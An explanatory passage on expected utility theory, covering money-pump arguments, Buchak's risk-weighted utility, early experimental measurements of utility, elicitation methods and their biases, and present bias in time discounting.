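so Gamble 1 is better. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11² × 1, or 0.0121, and Gamble 4 is worth 0.10² × 2, or 0.02, so Gamble 4 is better. The common picks are now consistent.

The formula resembles probability weighting, which psychologists use to describe people who treat chances as larger or smaller than they are. Buchak's person, by contrast, knows the chances, and she cares about the spread of a gamble's outcomes as well as their average.

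Buchak's theory also changes the utilities an interviewer would derive. The violinist found the ordinary seat as good as a 0.8 chance of the leader's chair. If she squares probabilities, as Buchak's theory allows, the seat has a utility of 0.64, not 0.8. The interviewer therefore can't derive her utilities without first deciding whether a rational person may care about risk in this way.

One way to decide is to ask the person. Dietrich and colleagues quote the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who defines behaviour as rational for a person if they don't wish to change it after seeing it analysed. By that definition, Savage's first picks were irrational for him but would be rational for anyone who studied the table and kept to them. Mongin recommends experiments that record people's considered reasons as well as their choices. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, also holds that evidence about real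 people is relevant, because Savage's argument for how people should choose relies heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted.

### Money pumps

Defenders of the axioms want an argument that could persuade even people who find the axioms unappealing. The best known uses a money pump, a series of offers that leads someone to pay for a thing she could have kept for free. In a simple one, a woman swaps A for B and B for C, then pays a dollar to get A back.

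Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who could easily end up with circular preferences. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

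She can lose money in the same way. She starts with one lump, swaps it for three, swaps those for two, and then pays a cent to go back to one.

This version works only if she doesn't look ahead. If she knows all three offers are coming, she can reason backwards from the last one. She would accept it, so accepting the second would leave her with one lump and a cent less, and she prefers three lumps to that. She therefore accepts the first offer, refuses the second and keeps the cup with three lumps, without paying anything.

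Gustafsson closes this escape by changing the order of the offers. She again starts with one lump and knows what is coming:

1. She can pay a cent to keep her cup and end the trading.
2. If she refuses, she can swap her cup for one with two lumps and end the trading.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap her cup for one with three lumps.

At the third offer she would swap, because she prefers three lumps to one. At the second, she is therefore choosing between two lumps and three, and she would take two. At the first, she is choosing between ending up with two lumps and paying a cent to keep her present cup, so she pays. She could have kept the cup for free by refusing every offer, but given her preferences, she would have accepted the second.

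She might reply that paying for a cup needlessly is a different outcome from paying the same amount for the same cup when she had no free alternative. Gustafsson answers that if people could describe outcomes as finely as they liked, no series of choices would be inconsistent. He treats two outcomes as the same when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them.

Independence raises the same problem. The online essay *VNM expected utility theory* describes a parent who is indifferent between giving a car to her son and giving it to her daughter, but would rather toss a coin to decide. Independence forbids this preference, because a mixture of two equally good outcomes should be as good as either. The conflict disappears if receiving the car in a fair draw counts as a different outcome from being handed it. Similarly, winning nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 may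 be worse than winning nothing on a long shot, in which case the Allais picks could be consistent. Whether to allow these descriptions depends on what a rational person may care about, which the two sides dispute.

### Extending the argument to independence and completeness

Expected utility theory requires much more than preferences without cycles. Gustafsson claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and an argument for continuity that is almost a money pump.

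One argument for independence uses Savage's tickets. Suppose a woman makes the common Allais picks. She holds Gamble 3 and pays a dollar to swap it for Gamble 4. The organiser then reveals whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, she gets nothing. If it is, she has ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. If she now prefers $500,000 outright, as Savage did, she pays another dollar for it. Whichever ticket wins, she ends up with what Gamble 3 would have given her, minus the dollar or two she paid to swap.

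If she prefers the ten chances in eleven, the organiser can start her with Gamble 2 instead. She pays to swap it for Gamble 1. If one of the first eleven tickets then wins, she pays again to swap the certain $500,000 for the ten chances in eleven.

If the woman who prefers the outright gift looks ahead, she will refuse to pay for Gamble 4, because she can see that she would later swap it away. But if she starts with Gamble 4 and knows she will be offered the swap later, she expects to accept it, which would in effect turn her gamble into Gamble 3. She would therefore pay a dollar now to have the offer withdrawn, even though she could keep Gamble 4 for free by refusing the swap when it comes.

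These arguments assume that a rational choice depends only on the options still open. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability and defends it at length. Someone who shares Allais's view of risk can reject it. She chose Gamble 4 as part of a whole spread of possibilities, and she may think those that didn't come about still matter to what she should do now. Mongin reports that the economist Mark Machina defended the Allais picks by denying that the principles behind such step-by-step arguments are all sound.

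The argument for completeness is that a person who can't rank some options may make swaps that leave him worse off. Suppose a man can't rank a career in teaching against one in law, and still can't when teaching pays an extra $1,000 a year. He isn't indifferent between the two careers, because then the extra money would make him prefer teaching. If he is willing to swap any options he can't rank, he may exchange the better-paid teaching post for the law post, and then the law post for the teaching post without the extra $1,000.

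He can prevent this by never choosing an option that is worse than one he has already turned down. Once he has given up the better-paid teaching post, he refuses the worse-paid one. This rule never makes him act against a preference, since he has none between law and the worse-paid post. The coffee drinker, however, can keep her cup without paying only by refusing a cup she prefers. But the man's rule makes his choice depend on options that are no longer open, so it too conflicts with decision-tree separability. The arguments for completeness and independence therefore rely on separability, which their opponents have some reason to reject.

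Some writers, particularly in AI safety, have claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a strategy that is worse than another available one. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, does not prove that violating its axioms leads to a loss. A money-pump argument could supply that step, but the conclusion would then be only as secure as the argument's assumptions about rational choice.

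### What remains without completeness or continuity

A person who can't rank some options can still have utilities, but her utilities are a set of functions rather than a single one. Suppose the violinist prefers the ordinary seat to a reference lottery if the lottery's chance of the leader's chair is below 0.5, and prefers the lottery if the chance is above 0.9. In between, she can't rank the two. Her other answers stay the same, with teaching at 0.3 and giving up music at 0. Every function that keeps those values and gives the seat a utility between 0.5 and 0.9 fits her preferences.

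She prefers one lottery to another when every one of these functions puts it higher. An even chance of the seat or teaching is worth between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the function, while an even chance of the leader's chair or giving up music is worth 0.5. Some functions put the first lottery higher and others put it lower, so she has no preference between them. An even chance of the seat or giving up music is worth between 0.25 and 0.45. That range overlaps with the one for the seat or teaching, but she still prefers the lottery with teaching because every function puts it 0.15 higher. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of this kind represents any preferences that satisfy independence, transitivity and a suitable form of continuity.

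Dropping continuity doesn't quite create a money pump. Recall the woman who would not accept even the tiniest chance of death to get a second dollar. If she had two dollars and a risk of death, however small, she would pay nearly a whole dollar to remove the risk, but she would get something for her money. *VNM expected utility theory* cites Melvin Hausner's 1952 theory, in which such a person has several utility functions in a fixed order of priority, and each one after the first only breaks ties left by those before it. In the essay's example, someone might care about the colour of his socks only when it doesn't affect his chance of immortality.

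### A summary of choices or a measure of something in the person

Philosophers and economists who disagree over whether a preference is just a pattern of choice also disagree over what the numbers measure, even when a person satisfies every axiom. Behaviourists hold that the violinist's 0.8 only summarises how she would choose between the seat and various lotteries. Mentalists hold that it measures something in her mind that explains those choices, such as how strongly she wants the seat.

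Savage used both readings. He wanted preference to be determined by "decisions between acts and not by response to introspective questions". But as Dietrich and colleagues point out, he appealed to his readers' own thoughts and feelings when he argued that they should accept his axioms. His answer to Allais also relied on introspection. An observer could have seen from his choices alone that they were inconsistent, but Savage had to consult his own taste to decide which one to change.

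Allais was firmly on the mentalist side. According to Mongin, he asked people in his 1952 survey whether they preferred inheriting 10 million to inheriting nothing more strongly than they preferred inheriting 150 million to inheriting 10 million. Allais thought that averaging utilities made sense only if the utilities measured this kind of intensity, and he denied that von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers did so. Most of his opponents agreed that the numbers didn't measure intensity, but they didn't think the theory needed to measure it.

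The numbers might also measure pleasure. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad the outcome feels while it lasts. Experienced utility is closer to what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility."

Decision utility and experienced utility can differ. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Their choice gave the longer trial the higher decision utility, but its experienced utility was presumably lower.

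Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers are decision utilities. *VNM expected utility theory* concludes from this that nobody can knowingly sacrifice her own decision utility. A woman who gives up a holiday to nurse a friend may lose a lot of enjoyment, but her choice shows that she ranked nursing the friend higher.

### Comparing utility for risk with utility for time

If utility measures how much a person values money, it should be much the same whether she is choosing between risks or between payments at different dates, but there is no reason to expect this if it only summarises choices of one kind. This matters in practice because analysts often apply utilities measured in one setting to another. In medicine, for example, they use answers about risky treatments to value different patterns of health over a lifetime.

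Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?*, measured both kinds of utility in the same people. They ran two experiments and analysed the answers of 65 of the 68 students in Rotterdam and 50 of the 52 in Paris. The Rotterdam questions were all hypothetical, with amounts up to €1,000. In Paris, students had a one-in-twenty chance of playing one of the questions about gains for real and could win up to €200.

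For risk, the researchers used a series of choices to narrow down each student's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the student considered exactly as good as a lottery. For time, they used the same procedure to find a single payment today that was as good as one amount now and another later. The risky questions about gains used a chance of one half in Rotterdam and one quarter in Paris, and the delays were a year and six months. Because the chance and the delay stayed the same while the amounts varied, the researchers needed only one weight for each and could estimate the shape of utility separately. Their estimates therefore allowed for students who distorted probabilities or cared less about later payments.

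For risky gains, the utility curves were clearly concave, as Bernoulli would have expected. The fitted curves imply that half of the largest prize had about 61 per cent of the full prize's utility in Rotterdam and 69 per cent in Paris. For gains over time, the curves were almost straight, and the corresponding figures were about 50 and 49 per cent. Students in both cities also weighted losses more heavily than equal gains, more strongly for risk than for time.

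The researchers found no link between how sharply a student's curve for risk bent and how sharply the same student's curve for time bent. Such a link could still have pointed to a single kind of utility. The correlations for gains were 0.14 in Rotterdam and −0.04 in Paris, and neither differed reliably from zero.

The difference between the average curves is stronger evidence than the lack of a correlation, because a modest correlation could easily go undetected in samples of 65 and 50 people. The time results also rest on the assumption that the value of a payment at one date doesn't depend on payments at another. If students had simply added the two amounts, their curves would have looked straight for that reason alone. Abdellaoui and colleagues found only a few who might have done so, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

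Another drawback of testing with money is that people don't have to spend it on the day they receive it. A student might value spending in much the same way when choosing between risks as when choosing between dates, yet treat delayed payments almost as a simple sum because he can save or borrow. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a single utility for the things that money buys.

It does count against using a utility curve measured with gambles on money to value payments over time. For decisions that involve both risk and delay, Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest using two functions. The first converts each risky payment into a certainty equivalent, and the second converts those sure amounts into their value today.

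## The first measurements and the standard questions (1951–1985)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method works only if a person can say when an outcome and a lottery are equally good. This can be difficult because people may answer the same question differently the second time, and they may treat a stated probability as higher or lower than it is.

### Poker dice at Harvard

The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee were the first to publish a measurement of this kind. Their paper, *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), reported on ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen who had gambled for small sums between February and May 1949. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes the game in detail.

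Each player got a dollar at the start of a session. The experimenters showed a card with a poker hand, such as a pair of sixes, and a prize for beating it with one roll of five dice. They told the players the odds. A player could stake 5 cents on the bet or refuse it. The chances of winning ranged from two in three down to about one in a hundred, and the prizes from 2.5 cents to $5.07.

Two points on a utility scale are free, so Mosteller and Nogee gave refusing the bet a utility of 0 and losing 5 cents a utility of −1. If a player is indifferent between refusing and a bet that pays x with probability p, then

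0 = p·u(x) − (1 − p), and therefore u(x) = (1 − p)/p.

The prize that makes the player indifferent has a utility of 2 when the chance of winning is one in three, and 5 when it is one in six. The experimenters therefore only had to find that prize for each hand. They adjusted the prize and kept the chance fixed because, they argued, most people understand amounts of money better than probabilities.

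The axioms assume settled preferences, but Mosteller and Nogee's players sometimes accepted a bet and sometimes refused the same one. Psychologists who asked people to compare the brightness of lights had the same problem in the 1920s, and had ranked the lights by how often people called each one brighter. Mosteller and Nogee borrowed this idea and counted a player as indifferent to a bet that he accepted half the time. For each player, they found seven prizes that made him indifferent to a bet, and joined the resulting points with straight lines to draw his utility curve.

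This gave them a curve for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students' curves tended to be concave, meaning they avoided risk, while the guardsmen's tended to be convex. The Harvard Crimson reported that the guardsmen would bet without the fair odds the students insisted on.

Mosteller and Nogee tested the curves by using them to predict choices about more complicated bets, which offered one prize for beating a weak hand and another for beating a strong one as well. They conceded that the predictions "are not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct".

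### An even chance without familiar odds

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel thought the Harvard method had a deeper fault than weak predictions, because it couldn't separate a player's utility for money from the way he weighed the odds. Suppose a player stakes 5 cents on a one-in-three chance and is indifferent when the prize is 12 cents, although fair odds would pay 10 cents. By Mosteller and Nogee's method, 12 cents has a utility of 2 instead of the 2.4 a straight line would give, so his utility for money must be flattening out. But he would give the same answer if he valued every cent equally and treated a one-in-three chance as if it were 5/17, or about 0.29.

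In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955), Davidson, Siegel and Suppes solved this problem with Ramsey's even-chance proposition. They had dice made with one nonsense syllable, such as ZOJ, on three faces and another, such as ZEJ, on the other three. Students first chose between bets that paid nearly the same two amounts, but on opposite syllables. They passed Ramsey's test if they always chose the slightly better pair of amounts, regardless of which syllable paid which amount. All 19 Stanford students in the experiment passed. The experimenters published their full account in 1957 as a book, *Decision Making*.

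They then set the utility of losing 4 cents at −1 and of winning 6 cents at 1, and looked for four more amounts at equal steps of utility. For example, if a student finds an even chance of winning 6 cents or losing some larger amount exactly as good as losing 4 cents for certain, the larger loss has a utility of −3. They used that amount to find the next one, and so on. Since the students chose between whole numbers of cents, each answer gave a range. Here are the results for two students, alongside those for someone who cares only about the average amount of money.

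| Utility | Average money only | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26¢ | 14 to 18¢ | 31 to 36¢ |
| 3 | 16¢ | 11 to 12¢ | 12 to 18¢ |
| 1 | 6¢ | 6¢ | 6¢ |
| −1 | −4¢ | −4¢ | −4¢ |
| −3 | −14¢ | −11 to −10¢ | −12 to −11¢ |
| −5 | −24¢ | −18 to −15¢ | −34 to −30¢ |

Finding these amounts doesn't show that the steps are equal. If they are, a student must also value the two bets in many other pairs equally, and the experimenters checked those pairs too. Student 1, for example, had to choose between an even chance of winning 6 or 11 cents and an even chance of losing 4 cents or winning a larger prize. Someone who cared only about average money would take the riskier bet only if the larger prize was at least 21 cents. Student 1's own scale implied that he would take it when the prize was 18 cents and refuse it when the prize was 14, and he did both.

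Fifteen of the 19 students passed every check. Of the other four, two disliked gambling with their pay, and two were tense and seemed to know that their choices were erratic. Eight students repeated the measurement after a few days or weeks, two of them twice, which gave 48 comparisons between an old range and a new one. The ranges overlapped in 42 comparisons, including 23 in which they were identical. Four of the six comparisons without overlap came from one student, who had some difficulty with English.

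No student was cautious over the whole range of amounts, as Bernoulli's curve would require. Most were cautious about small losses and adventurous about small wins. The experiment is good evidence that some people's choices follow a utility scale closely, at least over an hour and with stakes of a few cents. It's weaker evidence about choices between a gamble and a sure thing. Davidson and colleagues needed one such choice to start the scale, and had to adjust the result for a third of the students, apparently because these students liked or disliked gambling itself. The researchers left such choices out of their checks.

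The method also needs outcomes that come in small steps, such as amounts of money, so that the experimenter can search for one with the right utility. Careers and illnesses mostly can't be varied this way. Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, adapted the design to outcomes other than money. Analysts who advise people on real decisions came to rely on simpler questions.

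### Certainty and probability equivalents

Most of these questions compare a sure amount S with a lottery that pays G with probability p and a smaller amount L otherwise. When the two are equally good,

u(S) = p·u(G) + (1 − p)·u(L).

Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, point out that an analyst can fix any three of the four quantities and ask for the fourth. Mosteller and Nogee had asked for G, but most analysts ask for S or p.

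Asking for S gives the certainty equivalent. Suppose £0 has a utility of 0 and £1,000 a utility of 1, and a woman finds £400 as good as an even chance of £1,000 or nothing. Then £400 has a utility of 0.5. The analyst can then ask about an even chance of £400 or £1,000. If she finds that lottery as good as £650, then £650 has a utility of 0.75. A few more questions fill in the curve, but each one builds on an earlier answer. If her first answer should have been £430, the later points will be wrong too.

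Asking for p gives the probability equivalent, such as the violinist's 0.8 for the ordinary seat. This question works for any kind of outcome, and no answer depends on another. Its drawback, which Mosteller and Nogee wanted to avoid, is that the violinist has to decide whether the chance should be exactly 0.8 or 0.75.

### Questions about health

In medicine, the probability equivalent is called the standard gamble. For example, an interviewer might question a man who expects to live 20 more years with constant back pain. The interviewer describes a treatment that would give him 20 years in full health if it worked and kill him at once if it failed, and asks what chance of success would make him indifferent between taking the treatment and living with the pain. If he says 0.9, then 20 years with back pain have a utility of 0.9 for him, on a scale where death is 0 and 20 healthy years are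 1.

The time trade-off leaves out the risk. The interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as 20 years with the pain. If the man says 16, each year with back pain counts as 16/20, or 0.8, of a healthy year. *Utility in action*, a textbook chapter, defines the quality-adjusted life-year as the time in good health that a patient finds equivalent to a year in ill health.

The man's two values for his back pain, 0.9 from the standard gamble and 0.8 from the time trade-off, can be consistent. The time trade-off shows only that 16 healthy years are as good to him as 20 painful ones. To turn this into a vNM utility, the interviewer also has to know how he feels about gambling with years of life. The 0.8 is a vNM utility only if every healthy year adds the same amount of utility. If utility instead grows with the square root of the number of healthy years, 16 of them have √(16/20),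 or about 0.89, of the utility of 20, which almost matches his answer to the standard gamble.

### Paying people to tell the truth

A person who gains nothing from an accurate answer may not think hard about it, and may even gain from a false one. If a woman owns a lottery ticket and a buyer asks for the lowest price she would accept, she has good reason to name a higher one. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a payment rule that removes this incentive to exaggerate.

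Suppose her ticket gives an even chance of £1,000 or nothing, and the lowest price she would accept for it is £400. She names a selling price. The experimenter then draws a price at random between £0 and £1,000. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells the ticket at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps the ticket and plays it.

Her asking price determines only whether she sells, and the experimenter's draw sets the amount she receives if she does. If she asks for £500 and the experimenter draws £450, she keeps a ticket worth £400 to her when she could have had £450. If she asks for £300 and the experimenter draws £350, she has to sell for £350 a ticket she values at £400. If the draw falls outside the range between her asking price and £400, the false price has the same result as the true one.

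Under expected utility, the value of naming a price is her average utility over all the prices the experimenter might draw. Naming £400 maximizes this average because, whatever price is drawn, she gets the money if it is worth more to her than the ticket and the ticket if it isn't.

The paper *Explaining the BDM* notes that experimenters often find the rule confusing to explain, and recommends presenting it as a list of choices. The woman chooses between the ticket and £1, the ticket and £2, and so on, and the experimenter picks one of her choices at random and carries it out. Answering honestly is then in her interest if she would never pick a gamble that is plainly worse than another available one, even if she doesn't maximise expected utility. But if she follows the reduction rule, and so treats the random draw and the ticket as a single lottery, the argument also needs the independence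 axiom.

Small errors also cost very little under this rule. If the woman asks for £420 instead of £400, she loses only when the draw falls between those two prices. That happens one time in fifty, and her loss is then £10 on average, so the expected cost of the error is about 20 pence. Although she has no reason to lie, she has little reason to work out her price to the nearest £20.

### Outcomes with several parts

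A job comes with a salary, a holiday allowance, a commute and colleagues. In principle the analyst can still ask for the probability equivalent of each complete job, but this takes too many questions. Ten possible salaries and ten possible holiday allowances alone make 100 jobs, and after fixing the best and the worst, the analyst would have to ask about the other 98.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), showed how to build the whole function from questions about one attribute at a time. Their method depends on a condition called utility independence. Salary is utility independent of holidays if the person's preferences between lotteries over salary stay the same at every fixed holiday allowance. If a woman with 10 days' holiday finds £38,000 as good as an even chance of £30,000 or £50,000, she must also find them equally good with 30 days. The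 method also requires holidays to be utility independent of salary.

Suppose her salary could be anywhere from £30,000 to £50,000 and her holidays from 10 to 30 days. The analyst gives each attribute its own scale from 0 to 1, where s is a salary's position and h is a holiday allowance's. Her answer about £38,000 puts that salary at s = 0.5.

Two further questions show how to combine the salary and holiday scales. The woman finds the job with the best salary and the worst holidays as good as a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the best job and a 0.4 chance of the worst. For the job with the worst salary and the best holidays, the gamble is equally good when the chance of the best job is 0.3.

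Because holidays are utility independent of salary, utility rises in a straight line with h at any fixed salary. At the lowest salary it runs from 0 to 0.3, so it equals 0.3h. At the highest it runs from 0.6 to 1, so it equals 0.6 + 0.4h. And because salary is utility independent of holidays, utility at any fixed holiday allowance rises in a straight line with s between those two values. This gives

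u = 0.3h + s·(0.6 + 0.4h − 0.3h) = 0.6s + 0.3h + 0.1sh.

With ten levels of each attribute, the analyst needs eight questions for each scale and two to join them, 18 in all.

The last term, 0.1sh, means that salary and holidays are worth slightly more together than apart, perhaps because the woman likes to travel. The term would be zero if she were indifferent between a gamble with even chances of the best and worst jobs and one with even chances of the two mixed jobs, the same test used for the sunny day and the sandwich. Here the gambles have utilities of 0.5 and 0.45, so she prefers the first.

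The term can affect which option has the higher utility. A job with £50,000 and 10 days' holiday has a utility of 0.6, and one with £38,000 and 30 days has a utility of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.65. If the analyst had dropped the last term and rescaled the other two weights to two thirds and one third, the jobs would have tied.

Utility independence is a claim about the person's preferences, and it can be false. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, gives the example of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. How much peanut butter someone wants depends on how much jelly there is, so a scale for peanut butter alone doesn't mean much. The analyst also has to avoid counting anything twice. A buyer who cares about the total cost of a house should not give separate weight to maintenance, which is already part of that cost. Abbas allows an exception for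 a buyer who takes pride in low maintenance for its own sake.

### The formats disagree

All these methods assume that a person has one utility for £400, whichever question is used to measure it. Suppose the woman who found £400 as good as an even chance of £1,000 comes back the following week, and the analyst asks for a probability equivalent, meaning the chance of £1,000, and otherwise nothing, that would be exactly as good as £400. To be consistent with her earlier answer she must say 0.5, but she says 0.6.

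£400 has a utility of 0.5 according to her certainty equivalent and 0.6 according to her probability equivalent. If someone offers her a choice between £400 and a 0.55 chance of £1,000, she should gamble according to the first figure but take the money according to the second. An analyst who asked only one of the questions would give confident advice without knowing that it depended on the question's format.

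Hershey and colleagues found signs of this problem in utility curves that other researchers had already published. An earlier review had collected 30 of them and classified the shape of each separately below and above a target. The most common pattern was risk-seeking below the target and risk-averse above it, which seemed to reflect people's own attitudes to risk. Hershey and colleagues sorted 28 of the curves by the type of question used to elicit them.

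| Question | Risk-seeking below target | Risk-averse above target |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | 16 of 17 curves | 13 of 17 curves |
| Probability equivalent | 2 of 11 curves | 3 of 11 curves |

The common pattern came almost entirely from certainty equivalents, and probability equivalents mostly produced the reverse. This doesn't prove that the questions caused the difference, because the curves came from separate studies of different people. Hershey and colleagues therefore ran experiments. The version of their paper published in 1982, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, reports that certainty equivalents generally make people look more willing to take risks than probability equivalents do. The woman's answers fit this finding, but the older curves fit it only below the target.

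The same paper identifies four other features of the questions that affect the answers: the sizes of the chances and prizes, whether gains and losses appear in the same lottery, whether the person is taking on a risk or getting rid of one, and the story around the choice. In theory, none of these should matter. For instance, asking for the lowest price at which someone would sell a lottery ticket should give the same utilities as asking whether she would give up a sure gift to get one.

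*Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (Hershey and Schoemaker, 1985) reports four experiments in which the same people answered linked questions. Some participants gave a certainty equivalent first and later a probability equivalent based on it, and others answered in the opposite order. For example, participants who had said that £400 was as good as an even chance of £1,000 would later be asked what chance of £1,000 was as good as £400. Their answer should be one half.

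This is a severe test because it doesn't assume that people weight outcomes by their stated probabilities. If the woman treats a chance of 0.5 as though it were 0.4, she does so in both questions, and the distortion cancels out. A mismatch therefore counts against theories that allow for probability weighting as well as against expected utility. Hershey and Schoemaker found serious mismatches in all four experiments. The size of the mismatches depended on whether the question was about gains or losses and on how cautious the person's first answer had been.

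Random errors can bias a utility curve, but Hershey and Schoemaker showed that they couldn't produce this pattern. They favoured the explanation that people shift the point from which they count gains and losses. When the analyst asks for a certainty equivalent, the woman sees a lottery that can only add to what she has. But she may think of the £400 as already hers if the analyst offers it and asks what chance of winning would make the lottery equally good. The lottery then offers a gain of £600 or a loss of £400, and if losses weigh more heavily than gains, she will want better odds.

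A calculation shows that this could account for her answers. If the value of a gain is proportional to its size raised to the power 0.76, £400 is worth half as much as £1,000. If losses follow the same curve but count double, then starting from £400 she will accept the lottery only if its chance of success is at least about 0.6.

This explanation may not cover every case. *Bias in Utility Assessments*, a follow-up published in 1989, found that the direction and size of the bias depended on the probability in the lottery and the gap between the prizes. Suggesting a starting figure to people could also change both.

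Much of the trouble seems to arise when people compare sure amounts with risks, so *Lottery Equivalents*, a note from 1986, proposes comparing lotteries only with other lotteries. The analyst might offer the woman an even chance of £400 or nothing, and ask what chance of £1,000 or nothing would be as good. If she says 0.27, then half the utility of £400 equals 0.27, and £400 has a utility of 0.54. This calculation still assumes that she weights outcomes by their stated chances, an assumption that the trade-off method of 1996 avoids.

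## Preferences that reverse as time passes (1955 to now)

An analyst can get conflicting answers by changing the format of a question or by asking about the same options on different dates. Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, offers a choice between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour, and then the same choice with both massages delayed by a week. Someone might take the shorter massage today but plan to wait for the longer one next week. When next week comes and the shorter massage is available at once, she may want it after all. She is then time inconsistent, because she no longer prefers what she planned although she has learned nothing new.

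### When a plan survives a second look

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz worked out when preferences reverse as time passes. He imagined a person with a fixed stock of wealth to spend over several years. The person multiplies each year's utility by a weight that depends on how far off the year is, and chooses the plan with the highest total.

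Suppose a man in 1956 has £20,000 to spend over three years, and his utility from each year is the logarithm of what he spends that year. He gives the present year a weight of 1, next year 0.6 and the year after 0.4. With logarithmic utility, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights, so he plans to spend £10,000, then £6,000, then £4,000.

He spends the first £10,000 as planned. But in 1957 the present year again has a weight of 1, and 1958, now only a year away, has a weight of 0.6. He divides the remaining £10,000 in that proportion, with £6,250 for 1957 and £3,750 for 1958. He breaks his plan even though nothing has surprised him and he values money as before.

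He would have kept to it if 1957 and 1958 had the same relative importance in both years. Write D(t) for the weight on utility t years away, with D(0) = 1. In 1956 the ratio of the 1958 weight to the 1957 weight is D(2)/D(1), and in 1957 it is D(1)/D(0). These are equal only if D(2) is the square of D(1), which for this man would be 0.36 instead of 0.4. The same argument applies to every later pair of years, so each weight must be the same fraction k of the one before, and

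D(t) = kᵗ.

Economists call this exponential discounting. Among weights that depend only on delay, it is the only kind that keeps every plan consistent.

Preferences don't reverse when the weights are attached to calendar dates. Strotz might value champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason is just as good in June as on the day itself. If the man had attached his weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 permanently to 1956, 1957 and 1958, he would have followed his plan. Rasmusen (2008) therefore argues in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* that reversals depend on whether people measure time from the present, not on the shape of their discounting.

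Strotz also noticed that adding up weighted utilities over time fixes a cardinal scale, as averaging over the outcomes of a lottery does. He saw no reason to assume the two scales are the same, and the experiments in Rotterdam and Paris later supported his caution.

### Present bias

Strotz suspected that most people give the immediate present too much weight compared with an exponential discounter. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used a simple formula for this, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had introduced in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next. The weights on successive periods are

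1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, and so on.

The number δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor. When β is below 1, it reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate, which economists call present bias. Psychologists had found that discount rates fall gradually as rewards move further away. In Laibson's formula the rate falls only once, after the first period, which keeps the mathematics manageable.

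Suppose a woman has a β of 0.7, a δ of 1 and utility proportional to money. She can have £100 on day 30 or £120 on day 31. On day 0 both payments are in the future, so they are worth 70 and 84 to her, and she plans to wait for the £120. On day 30 the £100 is immediate and worth the full 100, while the £120 is still worth only 84, so she takes the £100. Anyone with a β below 5/6 would do the same, since 100/120 is 5/6.

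An analyst could estimate both numbers with two matching questions. On day 0, the woman finds £100 on day 30 exactly as good as £100 on day 31, so δ is 1. She also finds £70 today exactly as good as £100 tomorrow, so βδ is 0.7. If her utility for money were curved, the analyst would first have to measure the curve.

Present bias can follow from concern for one's own future, though it may look like a weakness. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a forward-looking person should care about her overall well-being in every future period, including how she will then feel about what lies ahead. They also argue that anyone who does so is necessarily time inconsistent.

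A three-day example shows why. On day 3 her well-being is just that day's utility, u₃. On day 2 it is u₂ plus half of day 3's well-being. On day 1 it is u₁ plus half of day 2's well-being and a quarter of day 3's, which comes to

u₁ + ½(u₂ + ½u₃) + ¼u₃ = u₁ + ½u₂ + ½u₃.

On day 1 she therefore gives days 2 and 3 equal weight, but on day 2 she gives day 2 twice the weight of day 3. Her day 1 weights are Laibson's, with β = ½ and δ = 1. If on day 1 she cared only about day 2's well-being, the weights would be 1, ½ and ¼, and she would be consistent.

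### Planning, binding and resolving

A person who doesn't foresee her reversals will keep making plans and breaking them, and Strotz called such people spendthrifts. If she does foresee them, she can choose the best plan among those she will actually carry out, which he called consistent planning.

Suppose someone offers the woman £105 on day 30 in place of her choice between £100 and £120. On day 0 the £105 is worth 73.5 to her. If she believed she would wait for the £120, worth 84, she would refuse the offer. But if she realises that she will take the £100, worth 70, she should accept it.

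Foresight doesn't always change what a person does now. The man with £20,000 would spend £10,000 in 1956 even if he knew he would overspend the following year, because with logarithmic utility, his best share for 1956 doesn't depend on how he later divides the rest.

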